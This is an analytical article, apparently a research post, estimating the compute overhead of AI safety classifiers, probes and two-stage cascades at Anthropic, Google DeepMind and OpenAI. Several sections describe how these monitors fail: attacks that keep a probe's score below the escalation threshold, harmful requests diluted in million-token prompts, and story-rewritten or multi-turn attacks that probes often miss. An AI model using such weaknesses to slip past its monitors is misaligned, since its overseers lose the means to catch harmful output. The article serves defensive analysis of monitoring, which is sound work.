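Anthropic's prices give a rough idea of how much computation caching saves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists the charge for reading cached text as 10% of the normal input price. The price may not match Anthropic's costs, but such a large discount would be hard to offer if caching saved little computation.

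A classifier built on a different model from the one it guards cannot reuse that model's cache. Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a guide for developers, explains that each model has its own cache and that a second model must build one from scratch. The exchange classifier therefore has to process the full conversation at least once. *PGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that avoids this by reading the guarded model's activations, as Anthropic's probes do.

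### What the designs disclose about serving

A token-by-token classifier needs a streaming hook, a point in the serving software where another program can interrupt a reply that is already being sent to the user. Anthropic's commercial service has one. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers have been able to end a streamed reply since the Claude 4 models, and the feature is always on. The interrupted reply lists "refusal" as the reason it stopped, but the software returns it as a normal response rather than an error, so a developer who monitors only for errors will miss it.

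Anthropic's billing rules suggest that the classifier and the guarded model run in parallel. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a customer whose reply stops partway pays for the input and the text already sent, so Anthropic must send some text before the classifier has finished checking the reply. Anthropic does not say how much text it can send before the classifier has checked it.

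The same guide covers customers who have arranged for a second model to take over after a block. If the first reply was streaming, the second model continues from the text the user has already received. Anthropic tells developers to treat this partial text as incomplete and to discard it if no other model takes over. If the reply was not streaming, Anthropic drops the unfinished text and the second model answers without seeing it.

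The prompt check can also run in parallel with the chat model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a downloadable classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has one classification head for prompts and another for replies, and both label text as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The system sends the user's prompt to the chat model and the classifier at the same time, then passes each new token to the classifier as the chat model produces it. The chat model has to process the prompt anyway, so a fast enough classifier adds little or no delay to the first word. Cunningham and colleagues say that their exchange classifier assesses the prompt first, but they don't say whether the guarded model waits for the result.

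OpenAI's serving software seems able to pause a reply as well as end it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that run on the activations of two OpenAI models, Sol and Terra, and can step in while the model is writing. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the reply or let it resume. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* is less specific about timing but says that a reply may take longer during an extra check and will continue if it passes. In such a system, when the second check corrects a false alarm, the user still gets the answer after a short wait.

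## Where the 23.7% overhead figure comes from

Sharma and colleagues describe their 23.7% figure as an inference overhead, the extra cost of running the classifiers as a share of the cost of running the guarded model. They calculated it by multiplying average token counts by Anthropic's public prices, as an appendix to the 2025 paper explains, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Anthropic later described the figure as a rise in "compute costs", and Cunningham and colleagues called it a "23% computational overhead". Those descriptions could suggest that it came from measuring chip use, which it did not.

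### The token counts and the prices

The two classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Developers pay to use Anthropic's models through an API, which lets their programs send text to a model. Anthropic charges for each token the model reads and more for each token it writes.

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai. The average input was 19,322.88 tokens and the average reply was 607.22 tokens.

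The appendix links to Anthropic's price list without printing the prices, but other pages confirm them. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It kept that price for the October version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Claude 3.5 Haiku started at $1 and $5 in November 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a cut to $0.80 and $4 on 3 December, about two months before the classifier paper came out. Anthropic's *Pricing*, a list from later in 2025, has the same prices for both models.

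### Rebuilding the figure

The table gives the cost of one average exchange at those prices.

| Step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the input | 19,322.88 | $3.00 | $0.05797 |
| Sonnet writes the reply | 607.22 | $15.00 | $0.00911 |
| Guarded model, total | | | $0.06708 |
| Input classifier reads the input | 19,322.88 | $0.80 | $0.01546 |
| Input classifier writes its verdict | 1 | $4.00 | $0.000004 |
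| Output classifier reads the reply | 607.22 | $0.80 | $0.00049 |
| Classifiers, total | | | $0.01595 |

Dividing $0.01595 by $0.06708 gives 23.78%, so the published 23.7% was probably truncated rather than rounded. Haiku's launch price would have given 29.7%, so the calculation almost certainly used the December price.

The output classifier generates no tokens because its value head produces a score directly. It also processes few tokens, since the average reply is short. About 97% of the classifiers' compute goes to processing the input.

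For both models, writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, which allows a shorter version of the calculation. If N is the number of input tokens and M the number of reply tokens, then:

overhead = (Haiku's input price ÷ Sonnet's input price) × (N + M + 5) ÷ (N + 5M)

The 5 in the middle term is the price of the one-token verdict, which is five times the price of reading a token. The first factor is 0.267 and the second is 0.892, so the overhead is close to the ratio of the two models' prices. It is a little lower because Sonnet's reply is billed at the higher output rate, while the output classifier only reads that reply.

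### The guarded model's price sets the percentage

The classifiers cost about 1.6 cents per exchange whichever model they guard. As a percentage, that can be large or small.

| Guarded model | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost of an average exchange | Classifier overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 and $4 | $0.0179 | 89.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 and $15 | $0.0671 | 23.8% |
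| Claude Opus 4 | $15 and $75 | $0.3354 | 4.8% |

When Anthropic first deployed such classifiers commercially, on Opus 4, it said its tests suggested "only moderate compute overhead". If those classifiers cost about as much as the ones in the paper, the overhead was under 5% at list prices. "Moderate" would then cover overheads from 5% to 24%.

Overhead is a percentage of the cost of running the guarded model, so comparisons between papers depend on which model each one guards. Anthropic's later figure of roughly 1% is for traffic on Opus 4, and part of the drop from 23.7% is because Opus 4 costs much more to run than the model guarded in the earlier measurement.

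The size of the classifier matters just as much. Anthropic's red-teamed prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers also built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the price ratio was 1, and the same method gives an overhead of 89%. Sharma and colleagues say they moved to Haiku to reduce the overhead. At these prices, that change alone accounts for the fall from 89% to 24%.

When a prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges 10 cents for every million tokens that Claude Haiku 5.5 reads and 50 cents for every million it writes. The company launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10. At these newer prices and with the 2025 token counts, a classifier pair priced like Haiku 5.5 would add 4.5% to the cost of Sonnet 5. For longer prompts, Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much, which would bring the price ratio back to 25%. Because the price per token now depends on prompt length, the average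 input length is no longer enough to calculate the overhead.

### Why the prompted classifiers cost more

Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three prompted ones, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions and no further training. The zero-shot version had only instructions, the 32-shot version added 32 worked examples, and the chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning before answering. The paper reports that the fine-tuned classifiers had the lowest overhead of the four.

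| Classifiers | Tokens written per exchange | Cost per exchange | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Haiku | 1 | $0.0159 | 23.8% |
| Sonnet, zero-shot | 2 | $0.0598 | 89.2% |
| Sonnet, 32-shot | 2 | $0.0598 | 89.2% |
| Sonnet, chain-of-thought | 483 | $0.0670 | 99.9% |

The chain-of-thought classifiers roughly double the cost of the service. The input classifier wrote an average of 232.52 tokens of reasoning, and the output classifier wrote 250.46. Those tokens are 2.4% of the tokens the two classifiers handled but 10.8% of the cost, because written tokens are five times as expensive. For the output classifier, writing the reasoning costs about twice as much as reading the reply.

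Reasoning also takes time, which the dollar cost doesn't include. At 50 tokens a second, the input classifier would take almost five seconds to classify an input.

Fine-tuning alone barely reduces the overhead. A zero-shot classifier built on Haiku would have an overhead of 23.8%, because it would process the same text and generate only one more token than the fine-tuned classifier. The saving comes from using a smaller model, which fine-tuning makes accurate enough for the job.

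### Assumptions that could move the result

Sharma and colleagues assume for simplicity that the output classifier reads whole replies, that the classifiers' standing instructions are already in a prompt cache, and that API prices represent cost.

In use, the output classifier scores the reply one token at a time, which is presumably less efficient than reading the whole reply at once. Output tokens probably cost more than input tokens partly for the same reason. Charging the classifier's 607 tokens at Haiku's output price instead of its input price raises the overhead to 26.7%.

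The assumption about cached instructions makes little difference for the fine-tuned classifiers. The input classifier's template has roughly 600 tokens before the conversation and 120 after it, using Anthropic's rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word. Anthropic's tenfold discount for cached text applies only to the first part, because the closing question comes after the conversation. Counting both parts adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overhead.

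Counting prompt tokens makes a much bigger difference to the 32-shot classifiers, because their overhead figure leaves out the cost of their worked examples. In a related experiment, the researchers used only examples of fewer than 1,000 tokens. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, each classifier's prompt would include 16,000 tokens of examples. At the cached price, the two sets of examples would add about 14 percentage points, raising the 32-shot overhead to roughly 103%, and chain-of-thought would no longer be the most expensive option.

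The calculation also uses the full price for all 19,323 input tokens, for both the guarded model and the classifier. In a long chat, the model has already processed most of the input on earlier turns, so a real service could cache it. The next table uses a made-up figure of 90% for the cached share of the input and ignores the small surcharge for storing text in the cache.

| Input from the cache | Guarded model | Classifiers | Overhead |
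|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0671 | $0.0159 | 23.8% |
| 90%, for both models | $0.0201 | $0.0034 | 17.0% |
| 90%, for the guarded model only | $0.0201 | $0.0159 | 79.3% |

Caching matters far more than any of the smaller corrections. A company that caches conversations for its chat model but not for its classifier could have more than three times the published overhead.

Some evidence suggests that the 2025 method misjudges real costs. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the 50% higher cost of their exchange classifier to using a Haiku-sized model to evaluate outputs, where the earlier pair used a smaller one. Under the 2025 method, that change should have added about 3% at most, because replies are a small part of the text. Even at Haiku's output price, it would have added no more than 16%.

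Caching could explain the gap. If about three-quarters of the input came from a cache, reading it would be cheap enough that checking a reply at the output price would add the missing 50%. Alternatively, scoring replies in batches may repeat work, or the traffic may have had shorter inputs. Whatever the reason, checking replies seems to cost much more in practice than the 3% share in the 2025 calculation.

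### How good a guide prices are

The estimate uses retail prices as a stand-in for Anthropic's own costs. The ratio of prices matches the ratio of costs only if Anthropic makes the same profit margin on Sonnet and Haiku. If its margin were 50% on Sonnet and 70% on Haiku, to take invented numbers, the true overhead would be 14%. With those margins swapped, it would be 40%.

Haiku's price history is a good reason for caution about inferring running costs from prices. The previous model, Claude 3 Haiku, cost $0.25 and $1.25 per million tokens. Tech.co reported in *Anthropic's New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024) that Claude 3.5 Haiku was originally expected to cost the same, but it launched at four times that price, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted on his blog. TechRadar's *Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Haiku AI model is 4 times more expensive* quotes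 the company as saying it raised the price "to reflect its increase in intelligence". That explanation is based on the model's value to customers, which has no necessary connection with what the model costs to run.

| Claude 3.5 Haiku's price | Input and output price per million tokens | Overhead on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Originally expected | $0.25 and $1.25 | 7.4% |
| At launch, November 2024 | $1 and $5 | 29.7% |
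| From December 2024 | $0.80 and $4 | 23.8% |

The published overhead for the same classifiers reading the same text could therefore have been 7% or 30%, depending on a pricing decision. On the day of the December price cut, Anthropic also began offering a faster version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Amazon's chips for $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the same model had two prices at once. The token counts come from Claude.ai, where people use the model for free or by subscription rather than paying per token.

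Prices still give some indication of computing cost, because a company is unlikely to sell a model below cost for long and bigger models generally cost more to run. Prices are also public, so outsiders can check the result, which they could not do with an internal measurement.

FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations a model performs, would be a more direct measure. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used them later in 2025 to compare classifiers of four sizes with the largest model in the same family. They reported overheads of 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6%, which they described as illustrative. They said the true overheads depend on the models' architecture and the length of the prompts, details they could not share "for commercial reasons". The 25% for their largest classifier is close to 23.7%, but it is for a different model, so it does not confirm the earlier figure. The same post also gives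 an overhead of approximately 25% for using Haiku to guard Sonnet, which looks like the price-based figure rounded up.

### What the averages disclose about Claude.ai

The two token averages may be more revealing than the overhead, since companies seldom publish how much text their users send. On Claude.ai in this period, the average input had about 32 times as many tokens as the average reply. By Anthropic's rule of thumb for converting tokens to words, the average input was about 14,500 words and the average reply about 455.

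Most of the 14,500 words of input must be uploaded documents, earlier turns of the conversation and Anthropic's own instructions to the model, since few people type that much into a chat window. Each new message resends the earlier conversation, so a user who asks ten questions about a report sends the report ten times. At list prices, input accounts for 86% of Sonnet's cost for an average exchange, even though each output token costs five times as much as an input token.

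Sharma and colleagues give no median, so the typical exchange may have been much shorter than the average of about 19,300 tokens. Nine exchanges of 2,000 tokens and one of 175,000 would give the same average, and Sonnet could accept inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. If a few very long exchanges make up much of the total, 1,000 exchanges are also too few to justify two decimal places.

The classifiers would add only 13.8% to the bill for an exchange with 2,000 input tokens and an average reply, because Sonnet's output would make up more of the bill. They would add 26.0% for an exchange with 100,000 input tokens. The published 23.7% is a fair summary of the overhead on the total bill for the sampled traffic, to which long conversations contribute most. A company whose customers send short questions and get long answers would have a lower overhead with the same two models.

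Based on these averages, a cheaper output classifier could cut the classifiers' total cost, as the 2025 paper calculates it, by only about 3%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues focused on classifiers that read the prompt, partly because input tokens make up the vast majority of the text and cutting the cost of processing them was "more pressing".

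## Cutting the cost with probes and two-stage screening

A classifier that rereads every conversation uses a lot of compute, mainly because conversations are long. Developers can avoid most of that reading by building the classifier on activations that the guarded model has already computed. They can also run the more compute-intensive classifier on only the small share of traffic that a lighter one marks as suspicious. Anthropic's 2026 system combines the two methods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it uses less than a fortieth of the compute their exchange classifier used on its own.

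### What a linear probe computes

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Researchers call this total a logit. It can be any number, and a function called the sigmoid converts it into a probability:

p_t = sigmoid(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −4 becomes 0.02. Training the probe sets w and b and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

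Such a simple formula can work because the probe reuses what the guarded model has already computed. To answer a question about a toxin, the model has to compute something about what the question means, and the probe only has to find the pattern that goes with harmful questions.

### The 2025 study on reusing a model's computation

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how well a classifier could detect requests about biological weapons if it reused the guarded model's computations. They tried three linear probes, all of which read only the prompt.

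The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average, which a short harmful request in a long prompt barely changes. The EMA (exponential moving average) probe deals with this by scoring each token separately. It keeps a running average of the scores in which the newest token has half the weight, and its final score is the highest that average reaches. The suffix probe adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the last token, so the guarded model has to process some extra text.

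The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier that shares all the earlier layers with the original. They compared these methods with complete classifiers of several sizes. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised biology questions and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from another Claude model during red teaming.

| Method | Illustrative overhead | Detection compared with complete classifiers |
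|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which has 0.6% overhead |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between those with 2% and 9% overhead |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between those with 2% and 9% overhead |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the one with 25% overhead |

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The retrained layer did much worse than a complete classifier on examples like its training data, but almost as well on the unfamiliar test prompts. The researchers think this is because its shared layers come from a larger model, which generalises better.

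The attackers who wrote the red-teaming prompts had never faced any of these classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic was more optimistic in its 2026 post, writing that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The later system held up better against paid attackers than its predecessors, but those attackers faced a probe and a Haiku classifier together, so the result doesn't show how robust a probe is alone.

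### Training a probe to score unfinished replies

The 2026 probe screens replies as well as prompts, using activations from every layer. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on Claude Sonnet 4 with two changes to the basic method.

They first averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag:

smoothed logit at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16

In live use, the system replaces this with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the moving average. Of the window sizes they tested, about 16 tokens worked best, and more attacks got through with much shorter or longer windows.

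Their other change was to the loss. The ordinary loss penalises a classifier for correctly giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. The softmax-weighted loss gives most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

loss = the sum, over every token t, of v_t × BCE(y, sigmoid(s_t))

v_t = exp(s_t ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(s ÷ τ) over all tokens

Here s_t is the smoothed logit, y is the label and BCE is the binary cross-entropy from the earlier formula. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

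If an exchange has three tokens with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 2, their weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so almost all of the loss comes from the third token.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was correct not to flag it before the third token, and the weighted loss is small. If the exchange is harmless, flagging the third token is a false alarm that would have stopped a legitimate reply, and the weighted loss is three times the ordinary loss.

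On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, a probe trained with neither change let through the most attacks. A probe trained with both let through the fewest, and its attack success rate of about 1.4% was lower than that of the small language model Anthropic had used as a first-stage classifier and close to that of a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the complete classifiers did, which is one reason not to let it block replies on its own.

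### Why a probe is nearly free

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the computation required with Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. They describe the 27-billion-parameter version as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. On these figures, the probe does about 1/21,000 as much arithmetic as the classifier.

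The figure of 4,096 activations per layer appears to be wrong. A model's embedding table has one parameter per layer activation for each token in the vocabulary, so its size is the number of activations per layer times the vocabulary size. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first models in the series, lists 786,825,216 embedding parameters, which is exactly 3,072 activations times a vocabulary of 256,128. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,416 million embedding parameters for the 27-billion version. With a vocabulary of similar size, that means roughly 5,500 activations per layer, while 4,096 would give only about 1,050 million parameters.

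The mistake hardly affects the argument. Even with 5,500 activations per layer and twice as many layers, the probe would need about 1 million operations per token, or 1/8,000 of what the small classifier needs.

Running a probe involves more than arithmetic. The serving software has to copy the activations, compute the score and hold each token until the score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect on Reflection AI's model Beam, running on four graphics processors (GPUs). Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, and Beam uses about 23 billion for each token, so the probe adds about 0.0015% to the arithmetic.

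With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a GPU with Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own GPU reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's summary. But that arrangement used five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU was about 20% lower than without the probe. A larger service might lose much less by sharing one scoring GPU among several copies of the model.

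Anthropic has not published a comparable measurement. Its serving software may handle probes more efficiently, and its probe is simpler, but the Beam result is a reason to be careful with any estimate that assumes a probe adds no overhead.

### The cost of a cascade

In a cascade, a first-stage classifier reads everything and a more expensive second stage reads only what the first one escalates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost as:

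total cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

The escalation rate counts only harmless prompts, because harmful ones are too rare to affect the computing cost. In the tests, the second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model, which would add 100% overhead if it read everything. Adding a first stage cut that overhead by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy.

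When total overhead must stay low, the first stage that uses the least compute can be the best one because it leaves room to escalate more prompts. Under the formula, with total overhead limited to 5%, a system whose EMA probe adds 0.1% can escalate up to 4.9% of prompts, while one whose retrained layer adds 4.25% can escalate only 0.75%. The retrained layer was generally the more accurate first stage, but the probe did better when total overhead was below 5%.

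Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade without a probe. Its first stage was an internal model that escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage model was about a third as large and a third as expensive as the second. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of that cost, which matches the share in the paper.

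The next saving had to come from the first stage. A first stage that used no extra compute would have reduced total compute by 77%, whereas halving the escalation rate to 5% would have reduced it by only 12%.

### The cost column in the 2026 paper

The paper compares four systems in a column headed "Relative Compute Overhead (%)", which gives each system's compute as a percentage of what the older pair of classifiers used. The final system's 3.5% means that it uses 3.5% as much compute as that pair, not that it adds 3.5% to the compute needed to run Claude.

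| System | Reported relative cost | Share of traffic the main classifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | All |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | All |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | About 10% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 3.5 | About 5.5% |

The last two rows are consistent with each other. The two-stage cascade's computing cost is 27.8, which is 0.433 times that of running its second stage on all the traffic, so the second stage alone would come to 64.2. The final system also has a second stage built on Haiku 4.5 and escalates 5.5% of traffic to it, and 5.5% of 64.2 rounds to the reported 3.5. The researchers therefore probably calculated the 3.5 from the escalation rate and counted the probe's computing cost as zero.

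Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute by a factor of three compared with the first exchange classifier, but the drop from 150 to 64.2 is a factor of only 2.3. A full factor of three would have brought the cascade to about 22 instead of 27.8. The cascade may have used other compute that the paper does not list, or the "3x" may be a generous rounding.

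The total reduction in compute, from 150 to 3.5, is about 43-fold, which the paper gives as "over 40x". A factor of 2.3 comes from the newer model and more efficient software, and the remaining factor of 18 comes from using the probe to limit the second stage to 5.5% of traffic. In tests on stored conversations, the probe cascade was more robust than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The saving was much smaller on real traffic because the probe sent a larger share of it to the second stage.

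### How the final system reaches a decision

The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score. The two weights are strikingly close, given that the classifier takes thousands of times as much compute to run as the probe.

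Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On the stored attacks, the two ranked exchanges less similarly than a pair of language-model classifiers did. Combining them also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the same attacks they tested on, which normally inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well, so the effect was probably small.

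An attack that keeps the probe's score below the threshold never reaches the second-stage Haiku classifier, even if that classifier would easily catch it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already identified this as a possible new weakness of cascades. To reduce the risk, Anthropic sets a low threshold for escalation. An unnecessary escalation uses some extra computing but does not block the user. In the earlier cascade, the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming.

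Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording the system's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. The 5.5% escalation rate and the 0.05% share of traffic that the system would have refused both come from that month.

### Is the overhead about 1%?

Anthropic's post says the final system adds "roughly 1% compute overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The simplest check is to take 3.5% of the 23.7% overhead from 2025, which gives 0.8%. That is close to the quoted figure, but the calculation has two problems.

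The cost percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable. The 23.7% is for guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Opus 4 cost five times as much at list prices. The papers must also differ in their measure of cost or their traffic, because the exchange classifier cost 50% more than the older pair in the 2026 paper but would cost only about 3% more by the 2025 price formula.

The cost can also be estimated separately from list prices. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of language models on legal documents, lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens. At the average lengths Sharma and colleagues reported for Claude.ai, reading one whole exchange costs about 2 cents. Reading only 5.5% of exchanges costs about 0.11 cents per exchange, averaged over all exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 had the same list price as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the earlier costs for an average exchange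 still apply.

| Basis of the estimate | Guarded model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% of the 2025 figure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% |
| List prices | Claude Opus 4 | 0.3% |
| List prices | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% |
| List prices, 90% of the guarded model's input cached | Claude Opus 4 | 1.1% |
| List prices, 90% of the guarded model's input cached | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4% |

The 90% figure is invented, but the last two rows may be more realistic than the others, because a second-stage classifier that runs only occasionally usually has nothing cached and must process the conversation from the beginning. All four price estimates assume that escalated exchanges are of average length, but these exchanges may well be longer, since a long conversation gives the probe more chances to detect something suspicious.

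The 1% overhead is therefore plausible for Opus 4, but it does not apply to every model. Anthropic tested the classifier on Sonnet 4.5 but quoted its overhead for Opus 4, which cost five times as much. If the overhead is 1% on Opus 4, list prices imply about 5% on Sonnet 4.5. Even 5% is far below the 2025 overhead, so the saving is large on either estimate.

### Why Google DeepMind's probes failed on long inputs

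Google DeepMind built its cyberattack probes to screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on activations from a single layer in the middle of the model, using 3,175 examples, none of them long. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the researchers made long test prompts by putting a harmful request before, after or within a large collection of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Designs that had worked on short prompts mostly failed on long ones.

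| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Max of rolling means attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% |

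The averaging probe fails because thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a few harmful ones, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had explained. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but small weights on nearly a million irrelevant tokens still add up. The moving average from Anthropic's 2025 study solves this problem by taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt, but in a million tokens of ordinary code there is a good chance that some passage will score highly by accident.

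Kramár and colleagues proposed two new designs. The MultiMax probe has several scoring functions, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each, so irrelevant text can't dilute the signal. However, it is prone to accidental high scores, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The max of rolling means attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. A high score therefore requires several suspicious tokens close together, much like the smoothing in Anthropic's probe. This design gave the best balance among the human-designed probes, and the researchers used it for their further experiments.

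They also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it found designs similar to MultiMax, the best of which performed about as well as the chosen probe.

Training on long prompts also worked, as the table shows, but it took 22 times the computing resources. The activations for all the long prompts do not fit at once in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. The two labs give opposite advice on whether to save activations for training. Google DeepMind saves them to disk, which makes new designs quick to test. Cunningham and colleagues recompute them each time, because their probe reads every layer and moving that much data would take longer than generating it again.

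Alfano and colleagues took a third approach for long sessions in which a model works as an agent. Their probe has a memory of 128 numbers that it updates at each token, and they labelled individual requests and actions rather than whole sessions. With every method set to flag about 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a large language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The two were nearly equal at detecting whether a session contained any harm at all, with the probe catching 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. The memory and the finer labels mainly help the probe find where the harm is, which matters if the system has to step in at the right moment.

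### Google's cascade and its cost

Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The uncertainty is wide enough that the probe could be more accurate than Flash.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only the prompts in between go to Flash. In Anthropic's cascade, every exchange above a single threshold goes to the second stage, so the probe can never block anything on its own. Google's design avoids running Flash on obvious attacks, but no second classifier checks the probe's most confident mistakes.

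The probe and Flash together made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found the same effect in some of their two-stage systems.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often its most accurate cascade uses Flash, 8% in a chart and about 3% in an appendix. A cost of one-fiftieth that of running Flash on every prompt would normally mean using Flash on about 2% of prompts, so the cost figure may describe a cheaper setting than the most accurate one. If running Flash on every prompt doubled the cost of the service, the cascade would add about 2%, similar to the estimates for Anthropic's system.

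### Weakness to attackers who adapt

The weighted error rates are low despite many missed attacks, because the weighting counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, about twice as many of the latter as Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues call the story attacks adaptive red teaming, but each prompt was a single attempt that was not adjusted in response to earlier blocks. The researchers also tried giving the attacking model ten turns with feedback, but repeating the first turn worked better. A skilled person would probably learn more from being blocked than that model did.

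The findings shaped the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, presumably alongside other defences. Because their techniques do little against adaptive attacks, Kramár and colleagues suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users.

Alfano and colleagues report a better result from replaying attacks by an automated red-teaming system that had already beaten Beam's own safeguards. Their probe cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The red-teaming system had no feedback from the probe either, and the probe still missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

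## Reasoning monitors and models that check their own conversations

Probes and small classifiers produce a score without writing out any reasoning. Two newer designs use a more capable model to judge conversations. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a written policy and asks whether a conversation breaks it, limiting how much the model reads to save computation. Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation it has just taken part in, which takes less computation because some of it is reused.

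### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict.

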